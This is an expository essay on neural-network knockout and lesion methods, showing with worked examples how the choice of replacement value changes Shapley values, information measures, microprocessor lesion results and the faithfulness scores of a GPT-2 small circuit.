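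Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how strongly the activity of each pair of nodes was correlated before and after each single knockout. The knockouts that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the changes were unrelated to the Shapley values. They warn that such agreement between correlation changes and score losses can create false confidence in single knockouts. Both measurements come from the same damaged networks, so they would miss the same dependencies.

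### Measuring how two parts interact

A Shapley value averages over all combinations and so does not show which other parts a contribution depends on. To find out, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated an interaction for every pair of connections:

Iᵢⱼ = γ₍ᵢⱼ₎ − γᵢ (with j knocked out) − γⱼ (with i knocked out)

The first term is the Shapley value of i and j as a single part, with both intact or both knocked out. The other two terms are each one's Shapley value while the other is knocked out. Fakhar and Hilgetag call a positive result "net-synergy" and a negative one "net-redundancy".

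The self-connection of node 0 and the connection from −4 to 0 had the strongest synergy in the network. In a simplified version of this interaction, the score is 0 if the connection from −4 is intact and the self-connection is missing, and 1 in the other three cases. Restoring the self-connection first changes nothing, while restoring it second raises the score from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Restoring the connection from −4 first lowers the score from 1 to 0, while restoring it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is −1/2.

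Together the two connections contribute 0, because the score is 1 with both and 1 with neither. When the other is knocked out, the self-connection contributes 0 and the connection from −4 contributes −1. The interaction is therefore 0 − 0 − (−1) = 1. This counts as synergy, but the self-connection only prevents the damage that the connection from −4 would otherwise cause, and the network does just as well without either.

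To limit computation, Fakhar and Hilgetag used only 100 orderings for each of these calculations. They then searched for paradoxical effects only among interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean. They found several, mostly among synergistic pairs, but acknowledge that the threshold was arbitrary and directly affects the number found.

### Shapley values still depend on the replacement value

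To calculate a Shapley value, we must define v(S) for every set S, which requires deciding what a knocked-out part becomes. The three-node network computes C AND (M1 OR M2), where C is a constant and M1 and M2 are copies of T. For this network, v(S) is the accuracy.

With 0 as the replacement value, accuracy is 1 if C and at least one of the copies are intact, and 3/4 otherwise. Restoring C raises accuracy by 1/4 unless C comes first. It comes second or third in four of the six orderings, so its Shapley value is 4/6 × 1/4 = 1/6. Restoring M1 raises accuracy only if C is already back and M2 is not. This happens in one of the six orderings (C, M1, M2), so M1's value is 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24. By symmetry, M2's value is also 1/24.

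With 1 as the replacement value, knocking out C changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0. If either copy (M1 or M2) is knocked out, the output is 1 in every trial and accuracy is 1/4. Accuracy rises to 1 when the second copy is restored. M1 is restored after M2 in half of the orderings, so its Shapley value is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and M2's is the same.

The table adds two kinds of random replacement:

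| Replacement value | C | M1 | M2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Fair coin | −1/24 | 23/96 | 23/96 | 7/16 |
| Resampled, each node separately | 0 | 15/64 | 15/64 | 15/32 |

C is four times as important as M1 in the first row and irrelevant in the second. With a fair coin, its value is negative. If C returns first, accuracy falls from 9/16 to 3/8, because C no longer blocks any false 1s. If it returns after one of the copies, accuracy falls from 11/16 to 5/8. Accuracy rises only when C returns last, from 7/8 to 1. These changes of −3/16, −1/16 and 1/8 average −1/24. The usual interpretation of a negative value is that C hinders the network, but knocking out C alone lowers accuracy.

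Every row satisfies the axioms. M1 and M2 always have equal values, a node that never affects accuracy has a value of 0, and the values sum to the intact accuracy minus the accuracy with all three nodes knocked out. The axioms determine how to divide this difference, but its size and which nodes affect it depend on the replacement value.

The replacement value also affects interactions, so M1 and M2, which are both copies of T, can count as either redundant or synergistic. With 0 as the replacement value, they have a joint Shapley value of 1/8, and each also has a value of 1/8 while the other is missing. Their interaction is 1/8 − 1/8 − 1/8 = −1/8, which means redundancy. With 1 as the replacement value, their joint value is 3/4 and each has a value of 0 while the other is missing, so their interaction is 3/4, which means synergy.

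Software for the method leaves this decision to the user. msapy, a package from Fakhar and Hilgetag's group, requires a list of players and a "game function", which must specify what happens to a knocked-out part. The problem also arises when researchers use Shapley values to explain which words or image regions influenced a model. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) defines v in several ways from a model's attention weights, which set how much each part of the input draws on the others. It treats the resulting values as solutions to different games, each with its own assumptions about how the model works.

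### From 51 connections to 256 experts

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to much larger networks that they or others had trained rather than evolved. They calculated a unit's contribution to each element of the output separately, for example to each pixel of a generated image. This requires no additional knockouts, because each lesioned network produces a complete output and the Shapley formula can average each pixel's changes at the same time.

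In a multilayer perceptron (a simple layered network) and an image generator, Dixit and colleagues replaced the activity of knocked-out units with 0. In the language model Mixtral, they knocked out subnetworks called "experts". Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts each, 256 in total. For every token (a word or part of a word), a router selects two experts per layer and adds their outputs in a weighted sum. They left a knocked-out expert's contribution out of this sum.

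Testing every combination of the 256 experts would require 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, lesioned models, so their Shapley values can only be estimated from a sample.

There are several ways to exclude an expert from a sum. If the router gives two experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3, dropping the first leaves 0.3 times the output of the second, so the layer contributes less than usual. An experimenter could instead rescale the remaining weight to 1, much as Rauh and Ay rescale the weights of a neuron that has lost some of its inputs. The router could also select a substitute from the other experts in the layer. Dropping the expert tests how much the model relies on its output, while allowing a substitute tests whether another expert could replace it. An expert with a close substitute might therefore have a large Shapley value when it is simply dropped and a small one when the router can replace it.

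### Reproducing the recorded activity

An experimenter can avoid testing combinations across the whole network by examining one node at a time. Velez and Clune did this with their food-choosing networks in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*. Their Activation Record Knockout algorithm works backwards from an output and keeps, at each node, the smallest set of incoming connections that reproduces the node's recorded activity with an error no greater than a threshold. The error over n inputs is √(Σₖ(yₖ − ŷₖ)²/n), where yₖ is the node's recorded activity for input k and ŷₖ is its activity without the removed connections.

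The algorithm runs once from the summer output and once from the winter output. Connections that remain in only one result belong to that season, and connections that remain in both are shared by the two tasks.

An exhaustive search is feasible because the algorithm works on one node at a time. The networks have layers of 5, 12, 8, 6 and 2 nodes. If every node received input from the entire previous layer, there would be 216 connections and about 10⁶⁵ combinations of them. The algorithm would have to examine at most 34,816, because it never combines the connections of different nodes.

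The threshold determines how much the algorithm removes. Velez and Clune raise it in steps of 0.01 and keep the last value before the simplified network begins to lose fitness. In their worked example, this value is 0.70. The nodes' activity ranges from −1 to 1 and is usually close to one of these extremes, so an error of 0.70 means a node can have the wrong sign for about one input in eight. So although the simplified network performs as well as the original, its nodes may not compute the same things.

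To check the results, Velez and Clune cut single connections in the simplified networks. Cutting a summer or winter connection lowered only that season's score, while cutting a common connection lowered both.

These networks add their inputs, so the algorithm can drop a connection. In a network of logic gates, it would need to replace the removed input with an explicit value, and the result would depend on which value it used. If removed inputs become 0 in the three-node network, C together with either M1 or M2 reproduces the recorded output perfectly, so the algorithm would keep C and one of the two copies and discard the other. If removed inputs become 1, it would keep M1 and M2 and discard C.

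## Two systems whose parts are known: a digit classifier and a microprocessor

Nobody knows in advance what the parts of an evolved network do, so the results of a knockout can't be checked against a known answer. In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Hintze and Adami built a network in which they knew the purpose of every hidden node.

Hintze and Adami trained ten small networks on images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels in size, each to pick out one digit from the other nine. Each small network had 784 inputs, two hidden nodes and one output. They then joined the ten side by side, with no connections between them and no further training. The joined network has 20 hidden nodes, two for each digit, and its answer is the digit whose output is most active. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with 20 hidden nodes on all ten digits at once. It reached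 96 per cent accuracy after 43 passes through the training images. The small networks took much longer but reached 98 per cent on their own digits.

### Why they chose zero

Each hidden node has a value between −1 and 1, and each output takes a weighted sum of these values. Hintze and Adami considered several ways to knock out a hidden node. They rejected random values because an experimenter has to choose their distribution and range, and because the values still spread through the network, so the node is not disabled. They rejected constants of 1 and −1 because these enter every later sum. Such constants also give arbitrary results for a node that never varies. If a node is always at 1, forcing it to 1 changes nothing and suggests that it has no function, while forcing it to −1 may change a great deal.

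They settled on 0, which they judged closest to deleting the node from the network, but conceded that it can have undesirable consequences too. They also set all the node's incoming and outgoing weights to 0, though they pointed out that this adds nothing to the effect.

Knocking out the node that is always at 1 can cause an error, even though the node carries no information about the image. Suppose it has a weight of 0.5 to the output for "3" and −0.1 to the output for "8". For an image of a 3, the two sums are 1.2 and 0.9, and the network answers correctly. With the node at 0, the sums become 0.7 and 1.0, and the network answers "8". Forcing the node to −1 would shift both sums twice as far, to 0.2 and 1.1. Setting the node to 0 therefore reduces the problem that Hintze and Adami found with constants but does not remove it.

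Whether this error is misleading depends on the question. The node supplies only a constant, like C in the version of the three-node network that adds its inputs, and fixed offsets of 0.5 and −0.1 could replace it. If the question is which nodes pass on information about the image, 1 is the better replacement value for this node.

Zero also lies in the middle of the node's range, so setting a node to 0 does not turn it off. Zero is the mean for a node that is at −1 for half of the images and at 1 for the other half. But if a node is at 1 for nine images in ten and at −1 for the rest, its mean is 0.8, and replacing its value with 0 removes its average contribution as well as its variation between images.

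Random values drawn evenly from the range between −1 and 1 have an average of 0, so on average they shift each sum by the same amount as a knockout to 0, but they also add noise. For a weight of 0.5, the standard deviation of this noise is 0.5/√3, or about 0.29, which is enough to change the answer when two outputs are close.

In the joined network, knocking out both nodes of a digit fixes that digit's output at a constant. The other nine outputs still respond to the image, and the network still compares all ten. If the constant were higher than the other outputs usually are for an image of that digit, the network would still give the correct answer by default. Hintze and Adami found that knocking out the nodes that carry information about a digit destroys the network's ability to recognise it, so the constant was evidently too low to produce the correct answer by default.

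### Relay information

Hintze and Adami wanted to identify a digit's nodes from recordings and then use knockouts to check the result. For this purpose they defined relay information, the information that a set of hidden nodes passes from the input to the output and that no other hidden nodes supply. They divide the hidden nodes into a set R and the remaining nodes, 0, and define

I_R = I(label; answer; R | 0)

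This is the information shared by the image's true label, the network's answer and the nodes in R, given the states of the remaining nodes. Because the answer depends on the image only through the hidden nodes, this shared information equals the information the answer gives about the label beyond what the remaining nodes give. A version for single digits replaces the label with whether the image shows that digit.

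Relay information and Ay's unavoidable loss both measure what the remaining nodes could not supply. In the three-node network, with its constant C and its two copies of T, both are 0 for C, 0 for M1 alone and 0.81 bits for M1 and M2 together.

Twenty nodes have 1,048,575 possible non-empty sets, and testing all of them took a day on a desktop computer. Hintze and Adami therefore also used a greedy search, one that takes the best single step each time without looking ahead:

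1. Start with all 20 nodes in the set.
2. Try removing each node in turn, and measure how much information the set loses.
3. Permanently remove the node whose loss costs least.
4. Repeat until one node is left.

The search takes 210 measurements and about 30 seconds. At each size, fewer than 0.9 per cent of the possible sets carried more information than the set it found.

The search can fail when information is redundant. Hintze and Adami describe a case in which a group of three nodes carries the same signal as a group of two other nodes. Once only these five are left, removing any one of them loses no information, because at least one group remains complete. The search may therefore end with either group. Following every equally good option would find both, but would take far longer.

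Individual nodes also receive two scores. A node's essentiality is the information lost when it alone is removed from the full set. Its importance is the total information lost in the search up to and including its removal. In the joined network, both scores picked out the correct pair of nodes for each digit, apart from sampling noise. One node seemed to relay information about the digit 1, although removing it caused no loss. In the ordinary network, many nodes had high importance but low essentiality, which suggests that they hold redundant information.

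This fits an earlier finding about such networks. In *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (2018), Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami call information "smeared" if one node stores several concepts or several nodes share one concept. For example, if a node held 0.2 bits about a block's direction, 0.3 bits about its size and 0.5 bits about its location, knocking it out could not remove just one of the three.

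### How well information predicted the damage

Hintze and Adami then knocked out sets of nodes and compared the damage with the relay information of each set. Larger sets tend to carry more information and also to do more damage when knocked out, so the regression included set size as a second predictor. Relay information explained at least 75 per cent of the variance in damage in the joined network and at least 45 per cent in the ordinary one. It was a much better predictor than size. Hintze and Adami attribute the weaker result in the ordinary network to the spread of its information over many nodes.

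So even when the parts are known, information measures and knockouts agree only partly. Hintze and Adami give two reasons. Redundant nodes carry information, but the network may work without one of them. And a node with no function can still disturb the output when an experimenter changes its value. In the three-node network, holding M1 at 0 shows the first effect, and holding it at 1 shows the second.

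A third reason is how they measured information. To keep the calculation manageable, they made each node binary by sorting its values into two groups, but the knockouts acted on the actual values. If the difference between 0.3 and 0.9 affects an output but both values fall into the same group, the measure does not detect it.

A node can also carry information that the network cannot use. Handwritten 1s and 7s look alike, so the two nodes trained to recognise 1s may also respond differently to 7s than to other digits. In the joined network these nodes have no connection to the output for "7", so they can affect whether the network chooses "7" only by making the output for "1" win or lose. Only the known wiring shows this, and a recording might suggest that the nodes help to recognise 7s.

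The hidden layer's twenty binary nodes could form about a million joint patterns, but its measured entropy was only 3.319 bits, the same as for about ten equally common patterns. Knocking out one node by replacing its value will therefore usually create a pattern that the outputs rarely or never received during training.

### Information that no single node holds

Some information is redundant, held in several places at once, while other information exists only in a combination of nodes. Bohm and colleagues measured the second case with "fragmentation", the smallest number of nodes that together predict a given output perfectly. In their task of repeating earlier bits, 100 of 250 runs produced a perfect Markov Brain. In the simplest of the four Brains they describe in detail, predicting each output takes a single memory node. In another, predicting one of the outputs takes three.

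The Brain whose output is the XOR of two memory nodes uses them to delay a signal. One node stores the XOR of two successive bits, and the other stores the later bit. Taking the XOR of both nodes cancels the later bit and leaves the earlier one, which no other node holds by then. Bohm and colleagues compare this to a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key so that neither the key nor the encrypted message reveals anything alone. They call this method cumbersome but not rare.

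A small example shows how it affects recordings and knockouts. T is again 1 in a quarter of trials. Node K is a fair coin, node X is T XOR K, and the output is K XOR X, which always equals T. K alone carries 0 bits about T because it is independent of T. X alone also carries 0 bits, because it is 1 in half of the trials whether T is 0 or 1. Together, K and X carry all 0.81 bits.

Holding either node at 0 or 1 gives an accuracy of 1/2, as in the evolved Brain, because the output is then the other node or its opposite. Replacing the node's value with a fair coin flip or a value from another trial gives the same accuracy. The choice of replacement value doesn't affect the result of a single knockout here, unlike in the three-node network, because the intact node is random.

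The choice of knockout value matters again when both nodes are knocked out. If both are set to 0 or both to 1, the output is always 0 and accuracy rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If one is set to 0 and the other to 1, accuracy is 1/4. As with the joint knockouts of M1 and M2, accuracy varies with the choice even though the output carries no information about T.

Only single knockouts reveal K and X, while M1 and M2 show up in recordings but not in single knockouts to 0.

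The greedy search must also account for this difference. The formula for relay information treats the removed nodes as known, but Hintze and Adami's account of how the search handles redundancy, and the proof in their appendix, use only the information in the remaining nodes. If the removed node is treated as known, removing one of two copies loses the full 0.81 bits, since the remaining copy adds no information, while removing K loses nothing, since X still determines T when K is known. If only the remaining nodes count, removing a copy loses nothing and removing K loses 0.81 bits. The second calculation corresponds to a knockout, because the network can no longer read the removed node.

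Fragmented information may also make a network fragile. Bohm and colleagues studied Markov Brains that had evolved to catch some falling blocks and avoid others perfectly. Those with more connections carrying information lost more fitness through random mutations. Recurrent neural networks showed the same tendency, although they all had the same number of weights that could mutate.

### Information that disappears with a node

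A newer measure, the average degree of vulnerability, is the number of nodes whose individual loss would make a typical piece of information unavailable. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the easily confused average degree of redundancy, which is the number of single nodes from which that information is available. If three nodes are copies of a signal, redundancy is 3 and vulnerability is 0. If the nodes are instead three independent random bits and the signal is their XOR, redundancy is 0 and vulnerability is 3.

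The digit classifiers were trained with three hidden layers of five neurons each, among other layers, and every neuron in those three layers was then lesioned by holding it at 0. A neuron's share of the vulnerability is the information about the digit that is lost when that neuron is removed and all others in its layer are kept. This predicted the drop in accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the neurons identically. Within single layers, the correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Common shortcuts, such as the size of a neuron's weights or statistics of its activity, mostly failed to predict the damage.

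Gutknecht and colleagues explain why a neuron with no vulnerability can still matter. The other neurons may contain all the information needed to identify the digit, but the network's fixed weights may not extract it. Vulnerability is therefore a lower limit on the damage from a knockout.

This gap appears in an example with three nodes, each with a value of 0, 1 or 2. If T is 0, all three hold the same random value. If T is 1, they hold the three different values in random order. No node alone reveals anything about T, but any two do, because they are equal only if T is 0. Both redundancy and vulnerability are 0. Now suppose that T is 1 in a quarter of trials, that a gate outputs 1 only if all three values differ, and that an experimenter holds one node at 0. When T is 0, the other two are still equal and the output is correct. When T is 1, the output is correct only in the third of trials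 where the held node would have been 0 anyway. Accuracy falls to 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 5/6. The two intact nodes still determine T, but the gate's three inputs do not reveal which one is false.

Training can close this gap. Gutknecht and colleagues trained further networks while silencing one randomly chosen neuron of a layer at every step, a form of dropout. This left accuracy almost unchanged and reduced the layer's vulnerability to about a hundredth. Lesioning one of its neurons lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 in the layers of the standard networks. The neurons may now hold more of the same information, and the later layers may also have learned to compensate for a silent neuron. Holding the neurons at 1 instead of 0 would help to separate these two effects, because the later layers were not trained with that kind of lesion.

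### Lesioning a microprocessor

A microprocessor is a harder test because its parts are far removed from its behaviour, even though engineers know what each part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The simulation covers all 3,510 switching transistors and runs Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They let each game start up with no player, and counted a lesion as causing a loss of function if the chip failed to draw the game's first frame.

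Jonas and Kording lesioned one transistor at a time. The lesion stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, and only one game for 186. The other 1,565 lesions had no effect. (The four numbers add up to one more than the number of transistors.) About one transistor in twenty thus seemed specific to a single game, and they jokingly ask whether they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor".

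The microprocessor paper describes its lesions as removing or eliminating a transistor, but its methods section shows that each lesion forced the transistor's input high, which left the transistor permanently on. Physically removing a transistor would do the opposite, because a transistor is a switch and a missing switch never conducts. The experiment therefore used 1 as the replacement value, whereas actual removal corresponds to 0.

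The difference matters for the same reason as in the three-node network. In this type of chip, a gate outputs 1 unless its transistors connect the output to ground. A NAND gate has two transistors in series, so both must conduct to pull the output to 0, while a NOR gate has them in parallel, so either one is enough.

| Gate | Transistor A always on | Transistor A always off |
|---|---|---|
| NOT A | Output always 0 | Output always 1 |
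| A NAND B | Output is NOT B | Output always 1 |
| A NOR B | Output always 0 | Output is NOT B |

Leaving a transistor on is neutral in a NAND gate and disables a NOR gate, while leaving it off does the reverse. A transistor that conducts throughout the start of a game looks unnecessary if the lesion leaves it on, just as C does when an experimenter holds it at 1. Some of the 1,565 transistors without an effect may have looked unnecessary for this reason. Repeating the experiment with every input forced low would identify them and probably also change the list of game-specific transistors.

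### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording call their own result "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, and none is specific to one game. We learn little about what transistors do from a list of those that matter to one game, and the list is unlikely to hold for other games. Their criticism does not concern the replacement value.

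An adder shows how a general part can appear to be specific. To add two binary digits A and B, together with a carry from the previous position, a textbook adder passes on a new carry if

(A AND B) OR (carry AND (A XOR B))

If a lesion fixes the term A AND B at 0, the result is wrong only when both digits are 1. In the last position, this happens only when the program adds two odd numbers. A game that adds two odd numbers before drawing its first frame might crash, while one that does not would start normally. The lesioned part would then seem specific to the first game, although both games use the same adder for every sum.

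The measurement correctly shows that the transistor is necessary for starting that game on that chip. Even if it is necessary for only that game, it doesn't follow that the transistor is for that game. Whether it is necessary for only that game also depends on which games the experimenter tried. A transistor that is necessary for one game out of three may be necessary for half of the next hundred.

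Recordings led to a similar error. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neurons in visual areas respond to light. They knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they show have no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The relation probably came from differences between stages of the game.

They suggest that lesioning the chip would have been far more informative if they had also controlled which instructions it executed. A program that repeated one addition would show which transistors addition needs, and changing the two numbers would show which digit each transistor handles. Knowing beforehand that processors contain adders would also have helped, because an experimenter could then look for one.

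### The replies

Within days of the paper's release as a preprint, the cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming responded with a blog essay titled "False functional inference" (title given in Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works*, 2016). Fleming considered the problem familiar. He recalled a warning from his undergraduate psychology course that if a radio whistles after someone removes a part, the part's function was not necessarily to stop the whistling (quoted in NOI Group's *Ed Yong in The Atlantic*). The whistle comes from the remaining parts, as do the scattered changes in gene activity after HAP4 is deleted in yeast.

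The objection applies less well to the chip than to the radio, because a lesioned chip that fails to draw a frame has lost an ability without gaining a new behaviour. Tyler Benster's Stanford commentary, *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, comes closer to the difficulty by pointing out that the chip's designers did not assign transistors to particular programs. The experimenters measured behaviour by game, but the games do not correspond to any division of the hardware.

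This also limits better lesion methods, including the Shapley values that Fakhar and Hilgetag used to address the study's reliance on single lesions. Combining lesions doesn't help if the wrong behaviours are measured. If only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction, the transistors for that instruction will still have a high Shapley value for Donkey Kong and a low one for the other games.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that reverse engineering a system means summarising it faithfully in a description much shorter than the system itself. Storing a simulation of the whole system does not qualify, so Jonas and Kording's perfect simulation does not yet explain the chip. By the same standard, "these transistors form an adder" is an explanation, but a list of 3,510 lesion results is not.

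*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the criticism to methods for interpreting AI models, including activation patching, in which researchers replace a model's internal values with values from another input. It argues that these methods also map correlations onto systems whose organisation nobody has specified. That description does not fit activation patching, in which researchers change internal values and observe the result, as in a lesion study. But activation patching still has the problem of the Donkey Kong transistor, because a component necessary for one task in a language model may perform a general operation that the other tested tasks did not need.

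Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on artificial systems with known parts before relying on them elsewhere. The microprocessor is one such system. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses another, a constructed network with 24 components whose roles the experimenters chose and hid from the program that had to discover them. Three components are critical, and two have no effect. The network also has three redundant pairs, and three pairs whose members work only in combination or complement each other.

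Two further pairs consist of an active component and an idle duplicate. Lesioning the active one does damage, because the duplicate does not take over by itself. If the experimenter substitutes the duplicate for the active component, the function returns. Knocking out the active component to 0 would show that it is necessary, and knocking out the idle one would have no effect. The experimenter can discover the spare only by replacing the active component's value with the duplicate's.

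## A language-model circuit tested with averages and with other inputs

Researchers also use knockouts to test proposed mechanisms in trained language models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used them on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. They studied sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The circuit they found has since become the usual test case for methods of knocking out parts of a language model.

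GPT-2 small gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, which is higher for more probable words. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name, "John", from that of the right name, "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of the sentences. The logit difference is more sensitive than accuracy because a knockout can shrink it without changing the model's answer.

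The fitness of an evolved foraging agent depends on 150 decisions in a lifetime, each of which changes what the agent senses next. GPT-2 small instead reads a fixed sentence and predicts the next word in a single forward pass, from the first layer to the last. A knockout therefore cannot change the input, and repeating the knockout on the same sentence gives the same result.

### Twenty-six attention heads

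For each token in the sentence, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers. At each token, an attention head collects information from the sums at that token and earlier ones, weighted by how strongly it attends to each, and adds the result to that token's sum. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's sum separately and adds its output to that sum. After the last layer, the model rescales each sum to a standard size and converts it into logits.

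The circuit has 26 heads, most of them active at only one token. Its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that this name has occurred before.
2. At the last token, S-inhibition heads pick up this information and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John". (The S stands for the subject of the sentence.)
3. Three name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name, which raises its logit.

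Two other classes of heads detect the repetition in another way. The circuit also has two "negative name movers", which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and eight "backup name movers", which matter mainly when the regular name movers are missing.

### What an average keeps and what it removes

A head's output is a vector, so an experimenter cannot just choose between 0 and 1. Setting the vector to zero resembles removing the head, because the head then adds nothing to the running sum. But Wang and colleagues point out that later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a constant, just as the threshold unit in the three-node network relied on C. They also found that zero gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with an average.

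Wang and colleagues averaged head outputs over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "John and Mary went to the shop; Tom gave a drink to". Every ordinary test sentence repeats a name, so a duplicate token head's average output over those sentences would still signal a repetition. They calculated a separate average for each token position in each of their sentence templates, because the same position can hold a name in one template and a verb in another.

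These averages keep what a template's sentences have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. They remove which names appear and the fact that one of them is repeated. A head that only signals that a name comes next would therefore seem to do nothing. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recommend replacing activations with zero if researchers want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and with the mean if they take that decision as given.

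Templates make this kind of average possible because the tenth token plays the same role in every sentence of a template. The time steps of two foraging agents' lives do not line up this way. At step 50, one agent may be grazing while the other is still looking for the food zone.

An average can still be off-distribution, meaning that the intact network never produces it in normal use. For example, the average of a name mover's outputs for a hundred names may not match its output for any of them.

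### Knocking out the circuit, or everything else

The alternative to an average is a value from one other input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the model:

1. Run it on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its internal states.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
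3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one part's state with the stored one.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the restored state matters for the answer. Resample ablation usually does the reverse, running the clean prompt and inserting a state from another prompt. Chen and colleagues compared the first approach, denoising, with the second, noising, for AND and OR gates.

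The experimenter also has to decide which parts to replace. If the model needs the circuit, performance should collapse when the circuit is knocked out. Knocking out everything else tests whether the circuit is enough on its own, in which case performance should survive. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports both the accuracy of the circuit when the connections outside it carry resampled values and the accuracy of the rest of the model without the circuit, which should be close to zero.

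Wang and colleagues replaced all heads outside their circuit with averages. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87 per cent of its original value. Researchers call this kind of score faithfulness. But all the MLPs were left intact, and the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. So the result shows that these 26 heads are nearly enough when the MLPs are intact.

A proposed circuit can also score high on faithfulness while missing a backup, as when it contains C and M1 but not M2. Wang and colleagues use a similar example, two identical circuits joined by an OR, to motivate a test of completeness. They knock out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, and compare the results. In the three-node network, setting M1 to 0 gives an accuracy of 3/4 in the proposed circuit and 1 in the full network, so the test detects that M2 is missing.

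The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. They found only small gaps between circuit and model with random subsets and whole classes of heads. When they chose heads one by one to maximise the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's, but testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete. Faithfulness compares only the final output, whereas Velez and Clune's Activation Record Knockout also checks that each node keeps its recorded activity.

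### How far the score moves

Miller and colleagues list six choices that an experimenter makes in such a test, including the replacement value, the tokens at which to apply it, and whether to replace whole heads or single connections. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. Miller and colleagues then varied the choices for the circuit of Wang and colleagues:

- Replacing connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well above 100 per cent.
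- Resampled values gave lower scores than means. The difference was statistically clear for heads but not for connections.
- Replacing states at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
- Averaging over more sentences raised it.

A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections, so the version that tests connections is the most direct test of their hypothesis. Miller and colleagues therefore find its high scores worrying.

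The score also depends on whether averages are taken before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 6 for one sentence and 0.01 for another, and the circuit's is 5 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives about 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 83 and 10,000 per cent, with an average of about 5,000. Miller and colleagues found single sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes extreme scores on sentences where the model itself has little preference to the metric rather than to major defects in the circuit. But the ordinary variation is also large, so a good average can hide many sentences on which the circuit and model differ.

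A resampled value can also carry a wrong answer. In another task that Miller and colleagues examined, a model names which of three sports a famous athlete plays. With all its states replaced by means, the model was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. With states from a prompt about another athlete, it was right 0 per cent of the time, because the other athlete always played a different sport. Both knockouts removed the information about the original athlete and, like the joint knockouts of M1 and M2, differed only in the answer they put in its place.

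### A circuit that is right when the model is wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the 26 heads again and also checked whether the heads reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of their 100,000 test sentences. On their scale, 1 is the full model's logit difference and 0 is that of an empty circuit, so their scores are not directly comparable with the original 87 per cent.

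| Replacement value | Score | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampled | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants trained to match the model's output | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

With mean values, the circuit chooses the right name in about 85 per cent of the sentences that the model gets wrong, and it performs the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. Resampling reproduces more of the model's mistakes, but this is weak evidence that resampling reveals the mechanism better, because it also changes about one in eleven of the model's right answers. With only two names to choose from, any disturbance that favours the wrong one will reproduce some mistakes.

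The mistakes the circuit fails to reproduce mostly come from heads outside it. Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and token position, which raised the share of reproduced mistakes from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on new sentences. The circuit's agreement with the model on sentences the model gets right fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the added heads respond to the object that one person gives another. When the researchers replaced these heads' information about the original object with the information for "snack", the circuit switched to the right name in 107 of the 137 sentences whose mistakes it had newly reproduced.

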